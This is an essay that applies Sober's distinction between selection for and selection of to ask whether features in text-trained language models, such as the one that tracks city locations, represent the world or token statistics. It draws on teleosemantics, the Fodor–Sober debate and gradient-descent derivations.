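# Selection for and selection of world-tracking features in networks trained by gradient descent

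## Sober's distinction and the question about text-trained networks

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it learns, it acquires internal features, which are directions or patterns of activity that vary with some property of the input or of what the input is about. One of these features varies with the location of cities. When the network processes a city's name, a simple formula applied to its internal activity gives the city's approximate location. The network has learned only from text, so the feature also varies with how the city's name occurs in writing. This raises the question of whether training kept the feature because it varies with the city's location or because it varies with how the name occurs in writing.

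The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction that makes this question precise in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. There is selection of a property when it becomes more common or persists because the things that have it persist, whether or not the property helped them. There is selection for a property only when having it caused their success. Sober was writing about biological evolution, but philosophers of mind later used his distinction to explain what mental states are about. That use makes it relevant to what a language model's features represent, if they represent anything.

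### How training shapes a feature and how a probe reads it

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the number that training reduces. For a single prediction it is

loss = −ln p(actual next token),

so the network incurs a loss of about 0.11 if it gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on the current batch of text, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps some features have grown stronger or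 survived, while others have faded or given way. Retention, in what follows, means that training strengthens or preserves a feature. The loss contains no term for latitude or longitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, nevertheless found both. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. At any one layer of the network this activity is a list of several thousand numbers. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results, once for latitude and once for longitude. If A stands for the recorded activity, Y for the true coordinates and W for the coefficients, the fit looks for the W that minimises

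‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term discourages large coefficients. On places that they had kept out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network but, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn, not that the network uses it. This matters for the question about training because a feature that did not affect the predictions would not affect the loss either. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights lie close to the direction the probe had found. Some of these neurons respond to location and others to dates. Fixing one of the date neurons at different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. This is direct evidence that the model uses its information about dates, and the probe and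 the neurons make it likely that it uses its information about places too.

### The sorting toy

Sober explained his distinction with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). It is a closed container with several disks across its inside. The top disk has large holes and the disks below it have smaller ones. Of the balls inside, the red ones are the largest, the yellow ones are smaller and the green ones are the smallest, so anyone who knows a ball's colour also knows its size. If someone turns the toy upside down and shakes it, then turns it upright and shakes it again, the green balls end up at the bottom.

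Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of green balls. But the balls got through the holes because they are small, and their colour made no difference, so there was selection for being small and none for being green. Sober admits that counting a ball as successful when it reaches the bottom is a stipulation. If he had counted staying at the top as success, there would have been selection for being large, which is still selection for size and not for colour.

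In biology, the standard of success needs no stipulation. By Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to have greater reproductive success. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise. The same animals have both traits, but only the pumping helped them survive and breed, so there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. Sober was defending this conclusion against Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who denied that there can be selection for only one of two traits that always occur together.

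Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, spells out a counterfactual test that goes with the definition. A green ball that was not small would have stayed above, while a small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom. The definition concerns which property caused the balls to reach the bottom, and the test is a way of finding that out.

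### From selection to representation

The notion of a function links selection to representation. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why there was selection for the trait. Past hearts pumped blood, and this explains why animals now have hearts, so the heart's function is to pump blood. Because function depends on this history, a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function and counts as malfunctioning.

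Teleosemantics applies the idea to states that are about something. It is a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on functions, usually functions that selection or learning has fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what its members share is the thesis that the standards of correct and incorrect representation derive from the standards of proper functioning. Artiga gives a compact version in two steps:

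1. A state R represents a state of affairs S if and only if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing R when S obtains.
2. The mechanism has that function if and only if there was selection for it because it produced R when S obtained.

The standard example is a frog that hunts flies. It flicks out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past it in the right way, and it cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet by sight. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for the habit to keep frogs fed. Suppose the mechanism behind the habit was selected for because it produced a certain internal state when a fly was there. Then that state represents a fly, and it misrepresents when a pellet triggers it. The pellet causes the state on that occasion, but the state's function is to respond to flies, not pellets.

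Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's state represents a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. If the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented it.

One of these difficulties, the distality problem, bears directly on networks that learn from text. It is the problem of why a state should represent a distant cause and not a nearer link in the same causal chain. Frogs have only ever responded to flies by responding to the light that flies reflect and the image it forms on the retina. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks whether the thought of someone who sees a dog is about the dog or about the pattern of light on the retina. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic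 north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If there was selection for indicating the mud, there was also selection for indicating the magnetic field, because the bacteria find the mud by following the field. The toy offers no parallel, because a ball's colour plays no part in getting it through a hole. Sober's distinction alone therefore does not rule out the nearer link, and the proposed solutions add something to it, such as asking which response is the means to the other.

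### One feature, two covariations

The same kind of chain leads to the geographical feature. People write about cities in ways that depend on where the cities are. Their writing produces the token statistics of the training data, which are how often tokens occur together and follow one another, and the network learns from text with those statistics. A city's location is a distal state, meaning a state of the world far back in the chain. A feature that covaries with a distal state shows distal tracking.

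Token statistics alone carry a good deal of geographic information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors in place of a language model's activity. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated only from the words it occurs with in a body of text. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors for names of several words. Probes on these vectors recovered the coordinates of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's collection with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which do not confuse two towns of the same name, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.9.

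The probes could draw partly on associations between words. The vectors of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places lie closer to words connected with American universities and cities. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe cannot by itself distinguish a model of the world from such associations, but does not conclude that language models lack models of the world.

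Why should the company that words keep contain a map? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to distance. In their model the probability that two place names i and j occur near each other is

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d),

where P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the names, d is the distance between the places and C is some function of that distance. They prove, for places on an idealised regular grid, that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in smooth waves across the map, which lets a linear probe recover coordinates. Real places are less tidy. Even so, when they calculated the pattern for the 48 contiguous US states from distance alone, it agreed well with the patterns in word vectors and in a language model's internal activity.

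Karkada and colleagues also found that the structure does not depend on a few pairs of words. When they deleted every co-occurrence of one month's name with another's from their statistics, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and they carried enough information to restore the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe the time of year as a hidden variable behind the statistics of many words, and they suggest that geography works in a similar way.

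These results indicate that the feature covaries with location because it covaries with token statistics, which in turn covary with location. They leave open which covariation explains why training retains the feature, and there are two hypotheses.

- (H1) Training retained the feature because it covaries with a distal state, in this case the location of the city.
- (H2) Training retained the feature because it covaries with token statistics, and its distal tracking came along.

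In Sober's terms, there was selection for distal tracking under H1. Under H2, there was selection for covarying with token statistics and only selection of distal tracking. The location of the city would then be the counterpart of the green colour of the balls. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, comes close to H2 when discussing colour words. The activity that colour words produce in a language model partly mirrors the similarities between the colours. Williams points out that this may be a side effect, because the model may be exploiting a match with the way people use the words, and that usage happens to mirror the colours.

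Under H1, distal tracking helps explain why the feature stayed, while under H2 it plays no part in the explanation. Covariation with token statistics could also have played a part under H1, so evidence that token statistics mattered is not by itself evidence against H1. Both hypotheses also need a counterpart to reproductive success, since a network in training does not reproduce. Lower loss is the obvious candidate, but an argument is needed to show that a process that lowers the loss is selection in Sober's sense.

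H1 and H2 are different explanations of why the same feature stayed in the network. A ball in the toy is both small and green, and in the same way a single direction of activity, with a single set of effects on the predictions, is related in one way to a city's location and in another to the text about it. Gurnee and Tegmark encourage a mistaken picture of two features, a map and a table of word frequencies, competing for space in the network when they contrast "superficial statistics" with representations that reflect the real world. The map's accuracy doesn't show why the feature stayed either. Half of the small Llama-2 model's predictions fall within about 760 kilometres of the true place, against about 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. The model's feature therefore varies more closely with location than those vectors do, but a finer sensitivity to token statistics could have produced the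 improvement.

### What depends on the answer

If teleosemantics is right, then under H1 the feature represents where the city is, and under H2 it represents something about text, roughly which words tend to appear near the city's name.

H1 and H2 differ on what counts as an error. Suppose almost every document in the training data puts a small town in the wrong country because one early mistake was copied repeatedly. The feature follows the documents, so a probe also places the town in the wrong country. Under H1 the feature misrepresents the town, but under H2 it is correct, because the town's name does appear in text with words associated with that country. The verdicts are reversed if the network has learned poorly and its activity for some other town departs from what the documents support but happens to match the town's true position. That activity is correct under H1 and mistaken under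 H2.

Williams describes a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and nobody retrains the network, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is wrong if the network's task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the network's training history to decide which task it has, even though the theory under discussion starts from a match in structure between the network and the world. A feature's history can therefore matter outside teleosemantics too. Someone who rejects every theory that uses history this way can still ask whether H1 or H2 is true, as a question about causes, but would need another way to work out from the answer what the feature represents.

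H1 and H2 also explain failures differently. Shea observes that misrepresentation explains why behaviour goes wrong, as when a man misses his train because he thought the time was earlier than it was. Suppose the copied mistake about one town causes a network to give a badly wrong distance between that town and another. Under H1, one can say that the network got the distance wrong because it misrepresented where the town is. Under H2, the feature represented the text correctly, and the error to be explained is in the documents.

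## Telling apart two properties that always occur together

The choice between H1 and H2 makes sense only if training can retain a feature because it covaries with one property and not because it covaries with another that accompanies the first. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) argue in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that natural selection cannot distinguish in this way between two traits that always occur together, because it has no mind. Gradient descent has no mind either, so if they are right, the question about the geographical feature may have no answer.

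### The argument and its premises

Two traits are locally coextensive if exactly the same members of a population have both, as with pumping blood and making a thumping noise. Call the traits T and T*. Sober sets out the argument as four premises:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true, for example that T would have spread and T* would not if the two had come apart.
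2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for.

It would follow that there is never selection for T without selection for T*.

The first premise draws on a point about language. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. Swapping the names can therefore make a true report of a belief false, and philosophers call such contexts intensional. "Selection for" works the same way. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines a wood in which the flies and the "ambient black nuisances" are the same things. A frog that catches one also catches the other, yet there could be selection for catching flies and none for catching black nuisances. Which frogs survived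 does not show which was selected for, so Fodor considers what would have happened if the black things had not been flies.

An intention could settle that. Fodor's example is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price because that is what she has in mind. Given that aim, she would still choose the best sellers if they had short roots. Natural selection has no such aim. A law could also settle the matter if it connected T, and not T*, with fitness, which is an organism's ability to survive and reproduce. Fodor doubts that there are such laws because the value of a trait depends so heavily on circumstances. For example, being big is not in general better than being small, and there are many creatures of both kinds. He thinks intentions and laws are the only options, but admits that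 he cannot prove it.

### Sober's reply

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, accepts the first and third premises and attacks the other two with examples from mathematical biology. He points out that comparisons such as big against small leave out the environment, and that general statements are possible once it is included. In an example he takes from the biologist R. A. Fisher, mating is random, an average son takes as many resources to rear as an average daughter, and some parents produce only sons while others produce only daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. If males outnumber females, there will therefore be selection for producing daughters.

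Fisher's result supports counterfactuals because it holds for any population that meets its conditions, including populations that never existed. But it follows mathematically from its assumptions, and some philosophers reserve the word "law" for empirical truths. Sober accepts either usage. If laws must be empirical, the second premise is false, because Fisher's result supports the counterfactuals without being a law or an intention. If laws need not be empirical, the fourth premise is false.

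His more important point does not depend on laws. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that science can separate causes from things that merely accompany them. If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, they can easily find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking the whisky without the ice, then iced water without the whisky. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that selection for raises a special problem. In a 2007 letter to the London Review of Books, Fodor allowed that biologists might study mountain hares to learn why polar bears are white, but pointed out that the hares played no part in the process that made the bears white. He wanted to know how that process, rather than biologists, could distinguish traits that occur together.

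Sober answers that selection for is causal by definition, so anyone who distinguishes causes from what merely accompanies them already accepts the difference between selection for and selection of. Biologists can treat hearts as the drinker treats whisky and ice, by asking how well animals would do if their hearts thumped without pumping or pumped without thumping. When two genes always occur together in a wild population, researchers can disable one of them in laboratory organisms, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms survive and reproduce. Although the researchers have minds and natural selection does not, the causal difference they discover existed before they intervened.

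These experiments use living organisms, while many claims about selection concern the distant past. Sober grants this but replies that it doesn't matter, because the argument would also rule out selection for one of two coextensive traits in the present.

In *It Got Eaten*, a review of the book, Godfrey-Smith reaches the same conclusion by considering a single animal. Its outer colour makes it easy to spot, and the genes that produce this colour also give an internal part a colour that no other animal sees. A predator notices the animal and eats it. The outer colour helped cause its death, but the inner colour did not. If that can be true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then there is selection against the outer colour. On Godfrey-Smith's account, biologists can learn what each trait does in the animal's life without first inspecting counterfactuals, which summarise what they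 have learned.

### The answer to the critics

In an update for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the theory of natural selection cannot explain what distinguishes a trait that causes fitness from a linked trait that accompanies it. They say they never denied that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, and they call that denial preposterous.

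They argue that Sober's definition leaves the theory with nothing to explain. John's being a bachelor does not explain his being an unmarried man, because the two are the same fact. If "there was selection for T" means only that T caused reproductive success, then selection for T cannot explain why T caused reproductive success. This is correct, but biologists usually want to explain why T is common now. T is common because it caused the animals that had it to leave more offspring, and the offspring inherited it. Neither of those facts is the same as T's being common. Similarly, the fact that a feature lowered the loss during training could help explain why a finished network has it.

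The update also returns to the question of what mechanism could tell such traits apart. A scientist can suppress one trait and see whether the effect remains, take the system apart, or ask whoever built it. A breeder who wanted more milk or better wool can say that the floppy ears and curly tails were an accident. Natural selection can do none of this. According to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, it responds only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which is the same for two traits that always occur together.

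Sober had already rejected a version of this demand. He argued that a trait's causing greater reproductive success and there being selection for it are the same fact, so no mechanism could stand between them. To require natural selection to identify the cause before it can favour the trait is to bring back the mind that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rightly exclude. The predator does not have to work out why it caught one animal and missed another. Fodor described Sober's toy as a filter with round holes that lets through round red marbles, and he had conceded that its structure is enough to make it sort by shape and not by colour. Sober asked why nature should not contain mechanisms that do the same.

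The two sides still disagree about whether there are laws of selection. Sober had compared selection with gravity, which has laws even though the force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances and needs no separate term for the sun or the moon. They think laws of selection would need a term for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, and as an example of how many that might be, they say they have heard that more than ten thousand species live in Central Park. They concede that this makes such laws improbable but does not prove that there are none. They also say that models like Fisher's do not describe causes at all.

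This may be a reason to doubt that a single general theory of adaptation is possible. But according to the update, natural history can still trace how white polar bears escaped notice more often than darker ones, and this is part of why polar bears are white. That is enough for H1 and H2, because each is a claim about why one feature stayed in one network, and neither requires a law about what all retained features have in common.

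### Flies, black dots and the target of selection

Selection can therefore be for only one of two properties that always occur together. It is harder to say whether Sober's distinction can also determine what a state represents. Many defenders of teleosemantics have used it for this purpose, usually with the frog as their example. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths criticised this practice in 1995 and named it the target of selection argument. Artiga examines both the argument and their criticism.

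The frog's internal state occurred when a fly was near, and it occurred when something small and dark moved past. Either covariation could explain why frogs with the detector did well. The target of selection argument tries to choose between them by imagining them apart:

- If the black dots had been pellets and not flies, frogs would not have evolved the detector.
- If flies had looked like red triangles and not like black dots, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles.

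The frog's state would still be connected with flies if flies looked different, but its connection with black dots depends on there being flies. Defenders of the argument conclude that the state represents a fly, and that detecting black dots is only how frogs detect flies.

Philosophers using the same method have disagreed about what the frog represents. Sterelny concludes that it represents a fly. Millikan and Shapiro conclude that it represents food, since frogs would have evolved to detect something else if flies had not been food. Price concludes that it represents something like a nutritious fly. Applying the method to the geographical feature would mean asking what training would have produced if the text about cities had not matched their locations.

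### The fitness-enhancing thing

Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning would make the frog's state represent a "fitness-enhancing thing" rather than flies or food. If flies had not improved the frogs' fitness, there would have been no selection for catching them, and frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did improve it. The connection with fitness is therefore more robust than the connection with flies. Artiga adds that every representation produced by natural selection would then have this same content, which is absurd. By a parallel argument, every retained feature in a network would represent whatever lowers the loss.

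Goode and Griffiths used the polar bear's coat to show where they thought the mistake lay. A thick coat is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, but a warm coat that wasn't heavy would have. So there was selection for warmth and only selection of heaviness, which is the right answer. The same reasoning implies that there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and none for being warm, because a warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, whereas a coat that improved fitness without being warm would have. But nobody needs to choose between these two properties, since the coat improved the bears' fitness by keeping them warm.

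They concluded that Sober's test applies only to properties that compete as explanations at the same level, as warmth and heaviness do. "Warm" and "fitness-enhancing" are descriptions at different levels, and both can be correct. They said the same about the frog. A population geneticist might describe the frog's state as representing fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist as representing flies, and a neuroanatomist as representing moving black dots. They thought the frog's state really has no single content, and that this does no harm.

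Artiga thinks their solution gives up the aim of teleosemantics, which was to derive content from natural facts such as a history of selection. On their view, what a frog represents depends on what the person describing it wants to explain. He grants that this objection will not trouble someone who already thinks the aim is hopeless, so he also argues that their diagnosis is wrong.

### Properties that can come apart

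Artiga begins with a clear case of properties at two levels, being red and being coloured. If a toy lets through only balls that reflect red light, it selects for being red, and also for colour as opposed to size. Sober's test cannot separate redness from colour, because that would require a red ball with no colour, which is impossible. The same problem arises with a functional property and the physical state that realises it. If pain is a functional state, and the firing of certain nerve fibres is one way of realising it, then those fibres cannot fire without pain.

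The polar bear's coat does not fit this pattern, because a coat can be warm without improving fitness, as in a hot climate, and can improve fitness without being warm. The candidate properties in the frog case do not fit it either, since a moving black thing need not be a fly, and a fly need not be black or nutritious. Because each property can occur without the others, both of the counterfactuals that Sober's test requires make sense. The candidates therefore compete, and Goode and Griffiths have not shown that the test does not apply.

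This reply works if a lower-level property has to guarantee the higher-level one. Goode and Griffiths could make the weaker claim that the coat improved fitness in the Arctic by being warm, even if warmth would not improve fitness everywhere. But their absurd result also has a simpler explanation. By Sober's definition, there is selection for a property when having it causes reproductive success. Saying that there was selection for being fitness-enhancing therefore means only that some property of the coat caused reproductive success, and that property could be warmth. Artiga himself warns that fitness is not the best example, because philosophers disagree about what kind of property it is. He identifies the real fault in the target of selection argument with the examples of flies, food and black dots, which avoid this problem.

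### Changing the detector as well as the fly

Sober's test changes one property of the coat and leaves the environment and the action of natural selection the same. The outcome in question also stays the same, since we ask whether the coat would have spread without its weight and whether it would have spread without its warmth. It would have spread without its weight, so the weight was not a cause.

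Suppose the frogs keep their actual detector and only the flies change. Artiga follows the literature in assuming, for simplicity, that frogs eat only flies. If flies had not been moving black dots, the frogs would not have caught them and would have died out. The frogs would also have died out if the moving black dots had not been flies, or if flies had not been nutritious. Each change removes the success that the test was supposed to explain, so the test, applied strictly, counts all three properties as causes.

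The target of selection argument avoids this result by letting the detector change along with the flies. It pairs flies that look like red triangles with frogs that detect red triangles, but those frogs have a different detector with a different history. One can ask what frogs would have evolved in such a world, or what changes to the toy would have brought the yellow balls to the bottom, but neither answer identifies what caused the actual outcome. Sober's distinction separates properties that were causes from properties that were not, such as the weight of the coat. The puzzle about the frog arises because several properties were causes, so the distinction cannot single out one of them.

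A defender could drop the appeal to Sober and hold that these counterfactuals determine content for some other reason. Artiga thinks this is unlikely to succeed, because it would make content depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose that flies nourish frogs because they carry certain proteins. According to the target of selection argument, whether the frog represents a fly or the proteins depends on what frogs would have evolved if flies had not carried them.

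If flies had not carried proteins X, frogs might have evolved to detect some other animal that did. But the other carriers might be too fast, too big or poisonous, or the structure of the frog's hunting mechanism might make a new detector very hard to evolve. It could then have been easier for frogs to keep catching flies and adapt their digestion to the proteins flies did carry. So the frog's state represents proteins X if the other carriers are easy prey, and a fly if they are hard to catch. The frog, its flies and its past meals could be the same in both cases.

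Artiga objects that even if all these facts were known, it would be implausible that they determine what actual frogs represent. A defender could stipulate that some equally catchable animal in the imagined world carries the proteins, but one could just as well stipulate that none does, and the content would then depend on which stipulation was chosen. Artiga does not reject all counterfactuals, since he accepts the ones in Sober's test. Retraining a network on altered text can lead to the same mistake, because the new network may differ for reasons that had no part in the history of the original feature.

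### When the distinction can decide

In a later paper, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga still holds that Sober's distinction cannot settle what such states represent. He also separates two sources of the difficulty, which are that one object has several properties and that a causal chain with several links connects the object to the state. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target moves in a certain direction across part of its visual field. The firing sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. The mosquito it catches is small, dark and nutritious, which are all properties of one object. The pattern of light on the dragonfly's retina is a link in the causal chain between the mosquito and the neurons, as token statistics are between a city's location and the feature.

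Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory can identify which link in a chain the neurons' firing represents. The method is to hold the firing fixed and look for what else explains the success of the system that responds to it. The dragonfly got a meal because a mosquito was there. The pattern of light mattered only because it led to the firing, so on this theory the firing does not represent it. Unlike the target of selection argument, this procedure leaves the detector unchanged. But it relies on a fact about how the animal uses the signal, which Sober's distinction does not provide, and it does not determine which of the mosquito's own properties the firing represents.

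Sober's distinction can decide between two properties only if each could occur without the other, even if they never do. Location and token statistics meet this condition, since a copied mistake can change the text about a town while the town stays where it is. The test must then change only one of the two properties, leave the selection process alone, and consider the same outcome, which here is the retention of this particular feature. The appearance of some other feature in its place would be a different outcome. Because the counterfactual is evidence about what actually happened, its truth must not depend on facts that played no part in the actual history, such as the speed of other prey in the frog's case.

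Even a test that meets all these conditions can rule out only a property that made no causal contribution. If distal tracking and covariation with token statistics both contributed, there was selection for both, and we would need a further principle, such as Millikan's, to determine which of them the feature represents.

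## What gradient descent keeps, and whether that is selection

Finding out why training retained a feature requires knowing what a training step responds to. This is easiest to work out at the last stage of a language model, where the network turns its features into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities.

### The update for one weight

Let f be the strength of a feature at some point in a text, and let w_y be the weight that connects the feature to the score of token y. The score is a sum:

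s_y = w_y · f + the contributions of the other features.

The network converts scores into probabilities with the formula

p(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where k runs over every token in the vocabulary. Putting this into the loss, −ln p(actual next token), which is also known as the cross-entropy loss, gives

loss = −s_actual + ln Σ_k exp(s_k).

Raising s_y a little lowers the first term only if y is the token that occurred, and it raises the second term at a rate equal to p(y). The loss therefore changes at the rate p(y) − 1 if y occurred and p(y) if it did not. Raising w_y by a small amount raises s_y by f times that amount, so the rate for the weight is f times the rate for the score. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, which gives the update

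Δw_y = η · average[(1_y − p(y)) · f] − η · λ · w_y.

Here 1_y is 1 if y occurred and 0 otherwise, the average runs over the batch of text, and η is the step size. The last term is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. The number λ sets its strength.

The quantity 1_y − p(y) is the model's error about y. Suppose a feature is +1 after the names of eastern cities and −1 after the names of western ones, and y is the token "Japan". The model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.2 after one eastern city and one western city. "Japan" comes next after the eastern city, so the error is 0.8, and multiplying it by the feature gives 0.8. Another word comes next after the western city, so the error is −0.2, and multiplying it by −1 gives 0.2. The average of the two products is 0.5, so the weight grows. This raises the probability of "Japan"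 after eastern cities and lowers it after western ones.

As the predictions improve, the errors shrink and the weight grows more slowly. A feature therefore gains influence only while it covaries with the error that remains. It could predict "Japan" very well and gain nothing, because other features had already removed the error. (Strictly, the average of the product is a covariance only if the errors or the feature values average zero. The errors do so once the model expects "Japan" as often as it occurs.)

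If the feature does not covary with the remaining error, only weight decay changes its weight. With a step size of 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, the weight loses 0.003% of its value at each step, and about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. A useful feature's weight instead settles where weight decay and the loss gradient balance. If decay shrinks the weight further, the predictions get worse, and the larger errors push the weight back up. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes the same result for parameters in general, where those that improve performance only weakly end up close to zero. Without weight decay, a weight that no longer affects the loss stays where the last update left it.

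### How the same signal builds the feature

Training also changes the weights that produce the feature. Raising f slightly at one point in the text changes the scores of all tokens at once, each in proportion to its weight. The benefit of a higher f at that point is

B = Σ_y (1_y − p(y)) · w_y,

which is positive if a higher f would have lowered the loss. Suppose f is itself a weighted sum of earlier features g_1, g_2 and so on, with weights v_1, v_2 and so on. Each of these weights then changes by

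Δv_j = η · average[B · g_j] − η · λ · v_j.

This has the same form as the first update. An earlier feature comes to contribute more to f if it is active where more of f would have helped. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of each step as the signal passes back. A feature usually affects the predictions by several routes, and the signals from all of them add up, so blocking one route stops that route from shaping the feature.

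Every term in these formulas stands for either a token of the text or a quantity inside the network, so none stands for the location of a city.

### Two features that predict equally well

Suppose that two features are perfectly correlated and one has three times the scale of the other. The first has the value x and the second 3x, and the weights of both start at zero. Since both updates contain the same errors,

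Δw_1 = η · average[error · x] and Δw_2 = η · average[error · 3x] = 3 · Δw_1.

The second weight grows three times as fast as the first. It also multiplies a feature three times as large, so the second feature contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much to the score. Weight decay shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. If the best prediction needs a total contribution of 10, the second feature contributes 9 and the first contributes 1. Both weights then stop growing because there is no error left. Without the second feature, the first would contribute all 10, but the total would grow only a tenth as fast.

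The exact ratio depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This roughly cancels the difference between the two gradients, so both weights grow at about the same rate, and the large feature contributes three times as much rather than nine.

The two features carry the same information about the next token, but training favours one because the network already expresses it more strongly.

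### What networks learn when two features are equally predictive

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied a visual version of this situation. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In some training sets they paired two of these properties perfectly (every triangle was red, for example), so either property was enough to give the correct label. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 such images, then fitted linear probes to the networks' internal activity to measure how well each property could be read from it.

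When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was much easier to read from the trained networks, and when shape and texture both did, shape was easier. Untrained networks already showed the same order, with colour easiest to read and texture hardest. In some layers of AlexNet, training made the less readable property harder to read than it had been before, although that property predicted the label perfectly.

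Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that differed in difficulty. The inputs were 32-bit strings. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100%. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one even though the hard one was the better predictor.

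A probe shows what a network represents, not what it uses, but later work on shortcut learning supports the same conclusion. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that happens to predict the label in its training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (roughly, how easily the network can extract it). When its experiments varied the two independently, networks sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one. Its mathematical analysis shows that this bias toward available features is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear kind, but not in a linear network.

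The example of the two scales, which is linear, is consistent with that because its features never disagree, so no error ever corrects the division of 9 to 1. If they sometimes disagreed, a linear model trained for long enough without weight decay would make the same predictions whatever the scales, which would affect only how quickly it reached them.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar images of coloured and textured shapes and identified further influences, including those in its title. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses availability using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's top eigenfunctions are the patterns across the inputs that training fits fastest. In the example of the two scales,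 the large feature supplies nine tenths of the kernel.

The 2026 study found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label, so the measure does not isolate ease of extraction. The study also tested two shortcuts on bird photographs, one that the network learned faster than the true label and one that it learned more slowly. The measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned after another one. This limitation fits the update rule, in which a feature's growth depends on the error that other features have left.

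These experiments show that a feature's usefulness for prediction does not fully explain why training retains it. If a network had two equally predictive features for the location of cities, it might keep the stronger one because it was easier to build. But the experiments cannot decide between H1 and H2, because colour and shape are properties that a network can represent separately, while H1 and H2 concern two covariations of a single feature. That feature has the same scale and is equally easy to extract under both.

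### Selection without reproduction

Sober's definition of selection for a trait requires a population of organisms in which the trait causes greater reproductive success. An ordinary training run has one network, and each step overwrites its weights rather than producing offspring.

The philosopher Justin Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that a trait can have a function without reproducing. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or last longer, than the alternatives in its population. He calls the second case differential retention. His main example is the selection of synapses, the connections between neurons. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does. The synapses compete for the fibre, and one stays while the others withdraw, without any of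 them making a copy of itself.

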